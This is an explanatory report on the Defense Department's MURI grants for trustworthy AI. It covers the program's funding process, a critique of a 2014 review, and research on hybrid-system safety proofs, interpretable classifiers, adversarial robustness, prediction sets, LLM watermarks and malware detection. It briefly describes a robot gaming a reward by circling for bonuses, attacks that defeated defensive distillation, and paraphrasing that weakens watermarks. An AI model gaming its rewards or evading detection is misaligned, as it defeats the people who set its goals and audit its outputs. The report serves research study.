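# What the US Defense Department's MURI grants for trustworthy AI have produced

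## How MURI grants work and what the 2014 review of the program found

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US Defense Department program that has given large grants to teams of university researchers since 1985. Three offices run it together: the Army has its Army Research Office (ARO), the Navy its Office of Naval Research (ONR), and the Air Force its Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). In each round the offices publish a list of topics that call for more than one discipline, and teams compete for grants that usually last five years. The 2026 list included fungal networks, deep ocean currents, hypersonic flight and several topics in artificial intelligence.

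Some of the AI grants relate to what people now call trustworthy AI, which here means work on robustness, explainability or assured autonomy. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs when an adversary or a change in conditions alters its inputs. For example, a robust image classifier still recognizes a stop sign after a vandal puts stickers on it. Explainability is how well people can find out why a model gave a particular output, such as which patch of a satellite photograph led it to report a missile launcher. Assured autonomy covers methods that give evidence, ideally a proof, that a self-directed system stays within stated safety limits, such as a proof that a drone's controller keeps it at least 50 meters from other aircraft in any wind below a given speed.

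MURI has no "trustworthy AI" category, so relevant work appears under other titles. Among the 22 topics that the Department of Defense (2025) published for the 2026 round, ONR asked for work on "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI", and AFOSR for work on "Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems". The AFOSR title can mislead, because the topic excludes "known questions of bias, fairness and transparency, which are not of interest here". AFOSR wants mathematics that can hold a machine to an ethical code, and its reading list includes a 2017 paper on control barrier functions, a control-engineering technique for keeping a moving system inside a safe region. This is closer to assured autonomy than to ethics in the everyday sense. Identifying MURI's trustworthy AI grants therefore requires checking each grant's title, topic and results, and borderline cases require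 judgment.

### Basic research only

MURI grants come from money appropriated for basic research, and the Defense Department will not consider proposals for applied work. The department defines basic research as study aimed at understanding fundamental phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind".

Under this rule, the grants can be expected to produce mainly papers. The Department of Defense does not ask for software, prototypes or hardware in return for a MURI grant, though each proposal must include a short plan for the data and software the team intends to share, and grant holders must file progress reports. The department also rarely restricts the publication of unclassified results. If few fielded systems trace back to a grant, that alone does not mean the grant failed.

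The offices still hope that the military will eventually use the research. On its program page, *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)*, AFOSR lists faster technology transition as a goal, along with advancing defense research and training scientists. Transition happens when a later military program, laboratory, contractor or product uses a research result. Only US universities can receive MURI money, so the companies and military laboratories that would have to use the results can join the research only if someone else pays for their share.

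### How a team wins a grant, and keeps it

*DoD's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program* (Belanich, Buckley and colleagues, 2014) describes how program managers, who are officials in the three offices, come up with topics and then monitor and guide the grants for years. It found that the Army tended to fund broad projects, through managers who oversaw fewer grants and did research of their own. Navy and Air Force managers tended to oversee more grants and spend less time on research, and their services funded more narrowly targeted projects. In all three services, a fairly small number of officials have a large say in which problems MURI takes up.

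Once the list is out, a team can send in an optional white paper of up to four pages. The responsible official, alone or with a panel, reads it and encourages or discourages a full proposal, but a discouraged team may still apply. The full proposal has a technical part of up to 25 pages. Government scientists judge it on scientific merit, potential to advance fundamental understanding and relevance to defense. They also weigh the team's qualifications, facilities and links with other laboratories, and whether the costs are realistic. Only government staff make the decision, though outside experts may advise them.

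On 29 October 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced $150 million for 20 teams at 57 US academic institutions in the most recent round. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which reports the department's release, the competition began with 451 white papers, and a panel of experts narrowed the field to 74 full proposals. About one white paper in six led to a full proposal and about one full proposal in four won, so a little over 4 percent of white papers led to a grant. With 20 awards for 22 topics, at least two topics got no grant.

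The round was small by recent standards. The department had expected to spend about $170 million. It had funded 30 teams with $221 million in 2024 (Department of Defense, 2024) and 25 teams with $179 million in 2021 (*DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards February 2021*, 2021). The competition was about as stiff in 2018, when the services made 24 awards from 436 responses, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov.

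A winning team gets up to $1.5 million a year. A topic may support six or eight professors, which works out at roughly $190,000 to $250,000 a year for each, and that has to cover students, travel and university overhead. The sum has grown only about 7 percent since 2014, when Belanich and colleagues put it at about $1.4 million a year, and prices have risen far more than that.

The five years are split into a three-year base period and a two-year option, which the government may decline. The recommended budget for 2026 is $4.5 million for the base and another $3 million for the option. The Department of Defense typically holds two in-person reviews of each project a year, and generally brings related projects together once a year for a program review lasting two or three days. It may also use peer reviewers from universities, industry and other agencies, whose opinions help decide which projects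 keep their funding.

One such gathering took place in Arlington, Virginia, on 22 and 23 August 2016, for the grants of the 2014 round. The Department of Defense's agenda, *Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program Review* (2016), describes the purpose as partly Pentagon oversight and coordination between the services. The organizers also wanted "transition partners and customers" to attend and assess the research's potential military applications. Attendees presumably formed frank opinions of individual grants, but the process does not seem to have produced a public evaluation of the AI grants as a group.

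### The 2014 review

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, completed a review of MURI as a whole in September 2014. It was one of the independent technical reviews that Defense Department policy calls for in basic research. But IDA's client was the department's own Director for Basic Research, whose parent office also helped IDA find the final reports of old projects.

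By then MURI had made over 600 awards in more than 25 years. Belanich and colleagues judged them on three dimensions:

- scientific impact, meaning publications, citations and any change in how a field thinks
- economic impact, meaning patents and commercial technology
- military impact, meaning new military technology or follow-on military research

For the quantitative part of the 2014 review, the reviewers used four metrics that they could apply across the government's historical records: publications, citations, patents and derived patents (later patents that build on an earlier one). They then interviewed program managers and the professors who had led projects. Based on the metrics and interviews, they chose 25 grants to highlight, about one in 24.

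Across the program, the average MURI grant led to around 40 peer-reviewed journal papers, which together collected over 1,000 citations. About a quarter of the grants produced patents, and those grants averaged roughly four each.

Dividing 1,000 citations by 40 papers gives a mean of about 25 per paper, but this is hard to interpret because a few papers get most of the citations. A grant with 40 papers could reach 1,000 citations if every paper had 25, or if one paper had 961 and the other 39 had one each. The patent average is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is about one per grant, although three in four grants had none.

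The first of the 25 highlights is work by the chemist George Whitesides and colleagues at Harvard, who used MURI money from 1987 to 1993 to study molecules that arrange themselves into a single orderly layer on a gold surface. They also found they could print patterns of these molecules with a rubbery stamp, a method known as microcontact printing. Their 1989 paper on the layers had drawn over 3,000 citations by the time of the review, as many as all the papers from three average grants combined. Belanich and colleagues also count five key patents, over 1,300 derived patents and 16 companies. They treat the work as a foundation of nanotechnology, a field in which the Army set up its own institute in 2002.

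A few grants like that can raise the average for a whole program. If, for illustration, the 25 highlighted grants had 10,000 citations each, the remaining 575 or so could average about 600 and the program's average would still be 1,000. The median or the full distribution would show how much a few grants raised the average.

The averages are a poor benchmark for AI grants for other reasons as well. Papers collect citations over time, and those from a 1980s grant have had decades longer to do so than those from a 2010 grant. Citation rates also differ between fields. And machine-learning researchers publish mostly in conference proceedings, so a count of journal papers would miss most of their work.

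The highlights come mainly from materials science, optics and electronics. One of them, a Berkeley grant called "An Integrated Approach to Intelligent Systems", is closely related to trustworthy AI.

The bigger problem is that the 25 projects were chosen because they had succeeded. Belanich and colleagues describe them in their abstract as "identified as successful". They are evidence that MURI money has sometimes funded first-rate work, but not of how often it has. Yet the summary of the review uses them to support the claim that the program has "regularly produced significant scientific breakthroughs". That is close to circular, because the best 25 of 600 grants are bound to be good. Some of the advice on which projects to pick also came from program managers, who had every reason to think well of grants they had proposed and overseen.

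The department has continued to cite achievements from IDA's list. All five achievements on the page for the 2016 meeting come from it, several in nearly the same words. The October 2026 release still includes microcontact printing as one of its three examples, along with fuel cells and X-ray imaging.

The published review also doesn't compare MURI with any other way of funding research. Belanich and colleagues may well be right that large, stable grants attract excellent people and give them room to take risks. But a competition that turns away most applicants will select researchers who were already productive and would have written many papers with other funding. The count of forty papers per grant therefore can't show how much MURI added. A fairer test would follow both the teams that won and the teams that narrowly lost. The department could do this with its own applicants, since 54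 full proposals went unfunded in the 2026 round alone.

Even the basic counts rest on incomplete records. The only caution Belanich and colleagues state in their summary is that researchers and officials had documented and acknowledged MURI support inconsistently. Researchers usually acknowledge support in a paper's funding acknowledgement, which names the grants behind the work, as in "This work was supported by the Office of Naval Research under MURI grant" followed by a number. This statement is the main public link between a grant and its results. When researchers omit it, or give a grant number without the word MURI, the program loses credit for work it paid for. If they thank five funders, each can claim the whole paper, which raises the separate problem of how to divide the credit. IDA recommended that the department regularly collect data on scientific, economic and military impact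 so that MURI would "receive full credit" for what it had made possible.

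## Grants awarded from 1996 to 2017, before trustworthy AI was a common aim

The Army funded "An Integrated Approach to Intelligent Systems", the Berkeley grant that IDA highlighted, from August 1996 to July 2001. Shankar Sastry of Berkeley led it with Anil Nerode of Cornell and Zohar Manna of Stanford. Much of their work concerned hybrid systems, which move continuously but also switch between distinct modes. For example, an airliner's position changes smoothly while its autopilot switches between straight flight and a banked turn.

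The whole system can be unsafe even if each mode is safe on its own, for instance if the switch to a turn comes too late. *An Integrated Approach to Intelligent Systems* (Sastry, Nerode and Manna, 2002), the grant's final report, notes that engineers "verified" air traffic algorithms by simulating them for long periods from various starting conditions. A simulation covers only the cases that someone runs, so the team wanted proofs that cover every case.

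### Keeping aircraft out of states they cannot escape

For example, suppose a drone flies straight at a wall and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/10 meters to stop, which is 10 meters at 10 meters per second and 40 meters at 20. If it is closer than that, it will crash even if it brakes. A safe controller can therefore leave the drone alone until its distance from the wall falls to the stopping distance, and then brake.

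Aircraft can't stop in midair, and neither crew can be sure what the other will do. Claire Tomlin, Sastry and colleagues therefore treated the problem as a game in which the other aircraft might make the worst possible move. In outline, the calculation runs backward from a collision:

1. Mark every state in which the two aircraft are already too close, say within 5 nautical miles.
2. Mark every state from which, whatever the first aircraft does, some move by the second brings the pair into a marked state a moment later.
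3. Repeat until no new states join the marked region.
4. Let the aircraft fly freely outside the region, and at its edge impose a move that stays out.

Control engineers call the marked region a backward reachable set. Switching modes changes its shape. Two aircraft that would collide in straight flight may escape if both can begin a turn, so the region shrinks, but the switch helps only if the turn itself stays clear of the marked states. Tomlin's group built its maneuvers from segments of constant heading, bank angle and airspeed, which pilots know and autopilots can fly. A short sequence of these segments also takes less computation than a freely chosen path.

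The computation needed for the guarantee grows quickly with the number of aircraft. Three numbers describe two aircraft in level flight at fixed speeds, two for relative position and one for relative heading. A grid with 100 values for each number has a million points. A third aircraft adds three more numbers, which increases the grid to a trillion points.

A proof about a model may also not hold for the real machine if the two differ slightly. Suppose a program keeps two aircraft apart if each turns at exactly 3 degrees per second, but not at 2.99. Many existing methods would classify that program as correct. Nerode's group proposed a stricter definition, under which a control program is correct only if it still works after sufficiently small changes in the physical parameters. I think this is one of the grant's more durable ideas, because a safety proof is of little use if it depends on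 an exact number that nobody can measure.

Since 1994, Manna's group had been developing STeP, a program that helps people construct proofs about other programs, and it used the grant to extend STeP to hybrid systems. The team also wrote HyTech, which checks hybrid designs, and SHIFT, which simulates them.

### The 2014 review's claims for the Berkeley grant

Belanich and colleagues credit the grant with over 200 papers in journals and conference proceedings and with 13 PhDs. Both figures seem to come from counting entries in the final report. Its publication list has roughly 200 entries, but they include duplicates, doctoral theses, in-house technical reports and manuscripts the team had only submitted. One entry is a NASA report on helicopter simulation from 1988, eight years before the grant began. The grant still produced far more publications than the average MURI grant.

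The table of degrees has 13 rows, but four are for master's degrees and one student appears twice, which leaves eight doctorates. The table also omits at least one doctorate, since the publication list includes George Pappas's 1998 Berkeley thesis.

The first of the review's two larger claims is that the grant played "a major role in establishing the field of hybrid control systems", and that the team organized the field's first workshops. The dates don't support the part about workshops. The grant started in 1996. Sastry and colleagues themselves cite a paper in *Hybrid Systems III*, published that year, and the first volume in the series appeared in 1993, after workshops in 1991 and 1992. Nerode, a leader of the team, was one of the first volume's editors, so he did help found the field, but before the grant began. The evidence for the grant's role in the field's next stage is better. In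 1998 Berkeley hosted the first workshop on "Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control", and Sastry and Thomas Henzinger, another of the grant's investigators, edited the proceedings.

The other claim is that military drones' "development was enabled by the seminal work done in this MURI". This can't be right as stated, because the military already had drones. The Predator first flew in 1994 and was flying over Bosnia in 1995, controlled by a crew on the ground. The grant's aircraft were modified Yamaha R-50 helicopters. In one flight test, Sastry's group tested whether a camera could be used to estimate a helicopter's position over a landing pad. The camera's estimates were noisier than the satellite and inertial readings but followed them, apart from gaps of about 1.2 seconds every 10 seconds while the onboard computer saved images to disk. This was useful research on autonomous flight, and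 later drones may have drawn on it.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), a paper on the grant's list by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, deals with a problem that now worries AI safety researchers. Programmers can give a learning system bonuses for making progress, but if a robot earns a bonus for each step toward a goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus leaves the best behavior unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for each state, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the factor by which the system discounts future rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses around any circle add up to zero.

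### Reading what a vision network has learned

Trustworthy AI was still not a visible theme when holders of 2014 awards presented their work in Arlington in August 2016. None of the 24 project titles on the Department of Defense's agenda mentions explaining an AI system or proving one safe. The closest is a Stanford project on visual scene analysis, led by Fei-Fei Li. Most explainability results from these years came from grants for computer vision.

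One of those grants, from the Navy, dates from 2010, as its number shows. That was two years before deep neural networks took over image recognition, so the Navy can hardly have planned a study of what such networks learn. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reports one, done at MIT. It examines a network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without being given labels for the objects in them.

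Zhou and colleagues first removed parts of each photograph, always choosing the part that least affected the network's score, until the network no longer classified the scene correctly. In 87 percent of bedroom photographs, the last correctly classified version still contained the bed. They then studied single units, the small elements of a network that each respond to some pattern. For each unit, they collected the 60 images that activated it most and paid online workers to name what the images had in common and mark any that didn't fit.

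In one late layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Six units responded to different types of lamp, and 15 to buildings. The network had mostly learned the objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

This was good evidence that parts of a network can have a meaning people recognize, but weaker evidence about what each unit does in general, because workers saw only the images that activated it most. A "lamp" unit might also respond, less strongly, to things unrelated to lamps. Zhou and colleagues say they can't rule out that the network also uses textures or parts of objects.

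### Answering questions with a readable program

A Navy grant from 2016 supported a different approach, which builds the readable steps into the system. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), by Jiayuan Mao and colleagues, describes a system that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as "How many red objects are there?" One part finds the objects, another translates the question into a short program, in this case "select the red ones, then count them", and a third runs the program. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the system misread the question or mistook the color of an object.

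The system learned from pictures, questions and answers, without anyone supplying the programs. During training, the translator got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a tenth of the usual training images, the system answered 98.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 51 to 68 percent for rival systems. With all the images, the best rivals did about equally well, so the main benefit of the readable design was that it needed less training data.

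It also remained accurate when the colors of the shapes changed. Mao and colleagues trained it on pictures in which cubes came in four colors and cylinders in four others, then tested it with the colors swapped. It scored 98.9 percent, whereas a system that had learned to tell shapes by their color would have failed. However, they had trained the components that separate color from shape beforehand and kept them fixed, which must have helped.

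Nearly all of these numbers come from computer-generated pictures of blocks, cylinders and balls. On real photographs, the system only matched existing methods. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) extends the approach to agents, and again cites the concept learner's ability to handle larger scenes and harder questions than it was trained on.

### Information pursuit

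At Johns Hopkins, an Army grant from 2017 supported a method that reaches a decision by asking questions, a little like a game of Twenty Questions. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, start with a list of questions that the user can understand. For identifying birds, the list has 312 questions, such as whether the belly is yellow. The method, called information pursuit, then works as follows:

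1. Start with a probability for each possible answer, here each of 200 species.
2. Ask the question that should reduce the uncertainty most.
3. Update the probabilities with the reply.
4. Choose the next question in the same way, given all the replies so far.
5. Stop when one species is nearly certain or no remaining question would help much, and name the most probable species.

The measure of uncertainty comes from information theory. If four species are equally likely, a question that splits them two and two yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single species from the other three yields about 0.81 bits on average. The method therefore chooses the two-and-two split. Question k + 1 is the q that maximizes I(q(X); Y | the first k replies), where X is the image, Y is the species and I is mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about Y.

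For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the first five replies established that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upper parts. That left four species. The sixth question, about a black breast, ruled out two, and the seventh, about the color of the back, ruled out the tropical kingbird. After nine questions the system was 99 percent confident, and the series of questions and replies serves as the explanation.

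The probabilities are hard to estimate because, after a few replies, hardly any training images match all of them, so counting matches no longer works. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak had introduced information pursuit in 1996, and earlier versions assumed that replies were independent once you knew the species. Replies are often related, though, since poor lighting can change the apparent color of the belly and the back together. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a generative model, a network that learns how replies tend to occur together, with hidden variables representing influences such as lighting.

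They compared the accuracy of information pursuit with that of a conventional network that sees the replies to every question, and with the best unrestricted network they knew of:

| Task | Information pursuit | Network with all replies | Best unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 91.0% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 85.6% | 88.4% | 96.7% |
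| Bird species | 76.7% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| News topics | 71.2% | 71.5% | 86.5% |

For birds and news, using only some of the questions reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from limiting the system to readable questions. The news questions cover only whether a given word appears, so the answers don't capture word order.

The explanations also vary in readability. Classifying birds took 14.7 questions on average, which a person can follow. Classifying news topics took about 199, even though the texts contained fewer than nine of the listed words on average, so a person could read the text faster than the explanation.

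Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their explanations are guaranteed to be faithful, which is true of the step from replies to species. But a conventional neural network supplies the replies, and nothing explains how it determines that a belly is yellow. The training labels make this worse because the team, finding the original labels noisy, gave every bird of a species the majority's features. If most birds of a species had black wings in their photographs, all of them got that label. A network trained this way could learn to recognize the species first and then output its usual wing color, even when the wings are out of sight. The explanation would still present that color as evidence for the species.

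Later papers addressed some of the practical problems. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced the generative model with a network trained to pick the next question directly. They report much shorter chains of questions than reinforcement learning produces. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) adds a way to learn the list of questions from data. Users then don't have to write the list, but someone has to check that the learned questions mean what they seem to mean.

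### A defense that did not work

The best-known robustness result with MURI support came from a 2012 Air Force grant. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley acknowledge the grant, several companies and a foundation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong output.

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues had proposed a defense called defensive distillation. It trains one network normally, then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, such as "80 percent a seven, 20 percent a one". Raising a setting called temperature during training softens the probabilities. When the temperature returns to normal for use, the second network assigns an extremely high probability to its top answer.

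On handwritten digits, defensive distillation had cut the success rate of an existing attack from 91 percent to 0.5 percent. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against a second attack. The following month, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that succeeded every time against defended networks, on both digits and small color photographs. These attacks needed changes to the images about as small as those that fooled undefended networks.

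Carlini and Wagner also explained why the defense had seemed to work. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change in the input would affect the output. In the defended network, the average size of the raw scores rose from about 6 to 482, and the gradient became so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The older attacks then failed, but the network could still be fooled. When they varied the temperature, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between it and the size of the change an attacker needed.

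The tests covered only two sets of small images. They are still enough to refute the claim that defensive distillation protects networks in general, because the attack worked reliably on standard examples. The narrow range of tests would matter more for a claim that a defense works.

Later surveys mostly accepted the result, though work on the defense continued. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers can see the defense as an example of "gradient masking", the term for defenses that hide the gradient. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a revised version by members of the original team, and a separate test on text-processing networks in which distillation made little or no difference.

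Carlini and Wagner asked anyone who proposes a new defense to try a powerful attack on it directly, and to show that adversarial examples made for an undefended network don't also fool the defended one. A defense that passes both tests may still fail against a better attack, and researchers need a proof to rule that out.

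## Grants awarded since 2018 for verifiable and robust AI

In April 2018 the Air Force funded research into such guarantees for damaged aircraft. The grant's title, "Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly", seems to be the first in MURI to state this aim for a learning system.

Few other grants for verifiable or robust AI followed. None of the 24 titles in the Department of Defense's *FY2019 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* indicates work on either. The department's 2020 list has an Army grant for "Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation against Adversarial Attacks", led by Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania. It also has a Navy grant for "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning", led by Richard Baraniuk of Rice University. I include the Navy grant because of its papers, although its title doesn't suggest trustworthy AI.

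Awards in this area peaked in 2021. The Department of Defense's list for that year includes a Navy grant, "Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI", led by Mario Sznaier of Northeastern University, and an Army grant on cybersecurity teams that combine people and software, led by Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin. The Army later funded a second team on Jha's topic, led by Farinaz Koushanfar of UC San Diego. Her grant was one of four late awards that shared $10 million over three years, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Additional Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards*. The four awards averaged $2.5 million each, a third of the usual amount.

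Later rounds include related projects but none directly on verifiable and robust AI. *UC San Diego Researchers Win Big* (Shultz, 2022) reports that the 28 awards of 2022 included a project led by Laurel Riek on robots that work with human teams. In 2023 the Department of Defense listed two Air Force grants on hybrid systems, the field of the 1996 Berkeley grant. The closest match in its 2024 list is David Held's project at Carnegie Mellon on robots that overcome unexpected failures.

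The calls for proposals suggest that interest has revived. In *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2024), ONR asked for work on "Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions", and the Navy's topic on monitoring generative AI followed a year later. But either topic may have gone without a grant, as the Army's 2021 topic on genetically modified diatoms did. The October 2026 announcement that Newsroom America reprinted gives totals but doesn't name the winners.

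### What a damaged aircraft can still do

Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin led the 2018 grant, worth $7.5 million, with partners at Northeastern and Princeton. The team wanted to reduce the number of drones lost to damage and sudden failures, according to UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu Leads $7.5 Million Project to Create Truly Autonomous Systems* (2018). Most machine learning needs large amounts of data, but a drone that has just lost part of its tail has only a few seconds' worth. The plan in AFOSR's *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly* was to combine that data with "side information", such as the laws of physics.

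For example, suppose the controller no longer knows how the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, affects the drone's rate of climb. Just after the damage it takes two measurements. With the elevator at 2 degrees the drone sinks at 1 meter per second, and at 4 degrees it climbs at 0.5. Suppose engineers also know that one degree of elevator can't change the climb rate by more than 1 meter per second. The controller can then work out what 5 degrees would do without trying it:

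1. From the measurement at 2 degrees, the climb rate must be between −4 and +2.
2. From the measurement at 4 degrees, it must be between −0.5 and +1.5, which is a narrower range inside the first.
3. If more elevator always means more climb in this range, the rate must also be at least 0.5.

So at 5 degrees the drone will climb, at between 0.5 and 1.5 meters per second.

An algorithm called DaTaReach does this for systems with many interacting variables. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, 2020) describes how it uses noisy data from a single short trajectory to bound how fast each part of the system's state can change. It then uses those bounds to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach next. If the whole region is clear of the ground, the aircraft will be too. A second algorithm, DaTaControl, chooses the next control input by solving an optimization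 problem that computers can solve quickly, then repeats the process with the new measurement. The companion paper, *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (2020), gives the bounds as explicit formulas, which helps when there is little time to compute the next input.

More data and more side information both tighten the region. Djeumou was Topcu's student, and the problem is the one AFOSR describes, so the grant very likely supported the work.

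The guarantee holds only if the side information is correct, and damage can make that information wrong. In the example, the third step assumed that more elevator means more climb. This assumption fails when a wing stalls, because raising the nose further then reduces lift. A proof based on it would still be logically valid, but it would not apply to the actual aircraft.

A later flight test applied the general approach to a six-rotor drone. In *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data* (2023), Djeumou, Cyrus Neary and Topcu trained a model of the drone on three minutes of manual flight, with known physics built in. A controller using the model then followed maneuvers that took the drone's speed and tilt to nearly twice the highest values in the training data. The model estimates its own uncertainty but doesn't strictly bound it, so the flight was more a test of the learning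 method than of guaranteed bounds.

The theory is hard even for much simpler systems. In *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Bounded Multiplicative Regret* (2021), Charles Fefferman, a mathematician on Topcu's team, and colleagues studied a problem in which the equation of motion has one unknown number. They found a strategy whose expected cost is within a constant factor of the best possible.

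Sznaier's 2021 grant, also worth $7.5 million, extends this line of research. Northeastern University says it concerns AI that must make correct decisions in changing environments, including unfamiliar conditions. One likely product is *Bounding the Distance to Unsafe Sets with Convex Optimization*, by Jared Miller and Sznaier, which acknowledges Navy and Air Force grants that appear to be Sznaier's and Topcu's. Their method computes a distance that a system is certain to keep from an unsafe region. A guarantee such as "never closer than 5 meters" is more useful to an engineer than a bare statement that the system is safe. But the method requires the system's equations of motion, which are not available for a damaged aircraft.

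### Prediction sets

Some of the best-developed work from Lee's group lets a model give several answers when it is unsure. A prediction set is a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), by Sangdon Park, Edgar Dobriban, Lee and Osbert Bastani, acknowledges a 2020 Army Research Office grant that is probably Lee's MURI. The guarantee is

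P[ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where X is an input such as a photograph, Y is its true label and C(X) is the set of labels the system gives. The inner probability is the share of future inputs whose set contains the true label. The outer one covers bad luck in the data used to set up the system. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sets contain the true label at least 90 percent of the time, and the procedure that produced them keeps this promise in at least 95 percent of the cases where someone uses it.

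Setting it up takes a trained model and some labeled examples that the model has not seen. With 100 examples, it works like this:

1. For each example, record the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Find the fifth-lowest of these numbers, say 0.08.
3. From then on, give every label with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the model then rates a new photograph as 70 percent truck, 22 percent tank, 6 percent bus and 2 percent tractor, the set is {truck, tank}.

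The fifth-lowest number is the right one because it produces sets that miss the true label for four of the 100 examples. If the real miss rate were 10 percent or more, the chance of seeing four or fewer misses would be at most 2.4 percent, which is within the 5 percent allowance. The chance of seeing five or fewer could be as high as 5.8 percent, which exceeds it.

The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works. It holds equally for good and bad models, but a bad model produces larger sets, which are less useful.

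It requires future inputs to resemble the examples. Suppose a tenth of the examples are night photographs, and the sets miss the true label in 2 percent of day photographs and 30 percent of night ones. The average is 4.8 percent, well within the limit. If the drone then flies only at night, the sets will miss the true label 30 percent of the time.

Park and colleagues address cases where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. If half of the new photographs will be from night flights, but only 100 of the user's 1,000 examples are, the user can keep those 100 and a random 100 of the 900 from the day. Setting the threshold on these 200 examples restores the guarantee, but it discards four-fifths of the data and probably makes the sets larger. The user rarely knows the new proportions exactly, so the method also accepts a range for them. The guarantee held in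 tests on altered versions of standard image collections.

Reweighting can't help if the examples include no night photographs. The method also can't deal with an attacker who picks the worst possible photograph each time, because its guarantee is about an average over inputs that arrive by chance. The result therefore doesn't cover the adversarial attacks mentioned in the title of Lee's grant.

### A watermark for machine-written text

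The best-known paper connected with Baraniuk's grant is probably *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, a partner in the grant. Its acknowledgements list the ONR MURI program, without a grant number, and several other funders. This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't show how much of the work the grant paid for.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among tens of thousands according to a score for each. The watermark changes the scores slightly:

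1. Use the previous token to seed a random number generator, and let it mark a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green".
2. Add a small constant, such as 2, to the score of every green token.
3. Choose the next token as usual, and repeat.

Adding 2 multiplies a green token's odds against any non-green token by e², or about 7.4. If the two were equally likely, the green token wins about 88 percent of the time. If the non-green token had a 99.9 percent chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", its chance falls only to 99.3 percent. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several tokens are likely, and it rarely forces a wrong word.

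To check a text, a detector recreates the green lists and counts green tokens. It needs the random number rule but not the model. Of 200 tokens written by someone who doesn't know the lists, about 50 should be green. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the total and γ is the green share. With 90 green tokens out of 200, z is about 6.5. Ordinary text exceeds a threshold of 4 about three times in 100,000, if its tokens are green independently of one another. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a careful detector counts each repeated pair of tokens once.

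Rewriting the text weakens the watermark. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people heavily paraphrase watermarked passages. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, so it could work on a long essay but not on a social media post. The method also can't detect text from a model that doesn't add a watermark.

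*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), by Sina Alemohammad, Baraniuk and colleagues, is more clearly linked to the MURI grant because it cites the grant's number. The researchers repeatedly trained new image generators on the output of earlier ones. Unless each round included enough fresh real images, the pictures became worse or less varied. This matters to anyone who trains models on internet data, which contains more and more AI-generated images.

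### Detecting disguised malware

*RS-Del* (2023), by Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues, is a result of Jha's grant that comes closer to what Carlini and Wagner's work called for, because it presents a defense with a proof. The paper comes mainly from the University of Melbourne, one of three Australian partners that the Department of Defense lists as participating without US funding. It acknowledges both the American grant and its Australian counterpart.

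Malware authors often alter a few bytes of a program so that a detector classifies it as harmless. Huang and colleagues' method makes many copies of the file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each, and takes a vote among the detector's classifications of the copies. If it deletes 99 percent of the bytes, ten altered bytes will all be missing from about 90 percent of the copies. Those copies could equally have come from the unaltered file, so altering ten bytes can't shift the vote by much. The proof also covers inserted and deleted bytes.

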